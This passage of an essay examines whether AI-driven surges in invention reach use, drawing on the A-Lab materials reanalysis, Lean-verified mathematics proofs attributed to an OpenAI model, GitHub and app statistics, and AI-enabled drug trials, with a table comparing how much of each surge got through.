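The same week, a team at Berkeley described the A-Lab, in which robots mix and heat powders and software identifies the result from X-ray measurements. The team reported making 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, reanalysed the measurements and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. They argued that the automatic analysis was unreliable. They also pointed out that the predictions gave each element its own fixed place in the crystal, whereas elements in real crystals often share places, so a supposedly new compound may be a known one.

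If they are right, the A-Lab had a problem before realisation began, because nobody had correctly identified what the robots had made. Faster robots would only have made more powders whose identity was in doubt. The 2023 figures also don't show how many of GNoME's crystals anyone has since made on purpose or sold. Even if none had been sold, that would mean little so soon, because earlier materials came into use slowly.

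### Mathematics, where a computer can check the result

A new proof needs no factory, trial or permit. Other mathematicians can use it as soon as they know it is correct, so checking is almost the only thing that could delay its use. In *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026), OpenAI presented its model's attempts at ten research-level problems and warned that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review".

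That August, OpenAI announced solutions to ten problems that had each been open for at least ten years. Quartz (2026) reports that they came as a 249-page manuscript, with complete versions in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, by thezvi, quotes a statement that finding the solutions would have cost roughly $2,000 in computing at the company's prices. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated its own arguments into Lean.

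Experts still have to confirm that each Lean statement means what mathematicians think it means, since a valid proof of the wrong statement is no use. But reading ten statements is much less work than reading 249 pages of argument. Here the machine that sped up invention also sped up checking, as the second view predicts for technology in general.

In October OpenAI released 722 manuscripts, many with Lean proofs, and said that results without a Lean proof could contain errors. Checking had therefore kept up only with the results that had one. If 200 manuscripts had no Lean proof, for example, and each needed two specialists for a month, checking them would take about 33 years of specialist work. A few hundred mathematicians could do it in a month or two, but they would have to set aside their own research, and only a few people may be qualified to judge any one paper.

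On the strict definition of an invention, checking a proof only completes the invention, and even a correct proof is still far from having an economic effect. Mathematics provides good evidence that verification need not be slow, but very little evidence about the later stages.

### How much of each surge came through

| Field | What increased | What got through | Share of the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
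| GitHub projects | Commits, up 145% | Releases, up 30% | About a fifth |
| iPhone apps | New apps, roughly doubled | Total early use, no higher | None visible |
| One software company | Pull requests, 3.1 times as many | Merged pull requests, 2.9 times as many | About nine tenths |
| Drugs | 117 AI-enabled drugs in trials | No full approval | None yet |
| Materials | 380,000 crystals predicted to be stable | 736 made independently | 0.2%, but not because of GNoME |
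| Mathematics, August 2026 | Ten proofs | Ten checked by computer | All |

The sizes of the shares are not comparable because the end points differ. A merged pull request is only partway to a user, while an approved drug is close to a patient. The order still makes sense, because results got through easily where a computer could check them or a company could decide to check less, and slowly where somebody had to observe a human body for a year. The apps lacked either quality or attention, and building them faster would not have helped because the developers had already built and published them.

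This last case counts against the assumption that additional inventions are equally good, and it fits the evidence on idle patents. Perhaps developers had already written most of the apps that people badly wanted. A surge in drugs for untreated diseases would not have that problem, because patients are already waiting for them.

### Tools that speed up only one stage

In these cases, machines sped up mainly one stage, but the second view depends on machines speeding up every stage. Both sides would therefore expect a low share in the table.

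A fairer test is whether a larger share of the extra work reaches release when newer tools do more of the later stages. On GitHub, moving from autocomplete to agents that work alongside the developer doubled the effect on releases, from 10% to 20%. But it tripled the effect on commits, from 36% to 109%, so the increase in releases fell from 28% of the increase in commits to 19%. The second view depends on the later stages starting to catch up, and these data, which end in early 2026, show no sign of that.

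The two software studies also disagree about why the gains grew over time. Demirer and colleagues find that the effect on the earliest users of Claude Code rose sharply when a better model came out. At the company He and colleagues studied, output grew as each developer used AI more, and had about doubled after nine months, but the researchers could not separate this from the arrival of better models. If better models are the main cause, a sudden improvement in AI would take effect quickly, but if people have to learn to use it first, the effect would take several months even if the improvement were very large.

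Organisations have also had little time to adapt. In Eastwood's article, Demirer blames working practices that predate AI, and suggests smaller teams, with more people merging, releasing and maintaining software. A software team can reorganise in weeks, so if human procedures are the main obstacle, releases should soon start rising faster than they have so far.

None of the four fields tests the slowest kinds of realisation. Software and mathematics need almost no construction, and no AI-enabled drug has yet needed more factories than the industry could supply. The surges were also small compared with the one Forethought expects. The software company could handle three times as many pull requests by reviewing them less carefully, but with a thousand times as many it would have to rely almost entirely on machines to check machine-written code.
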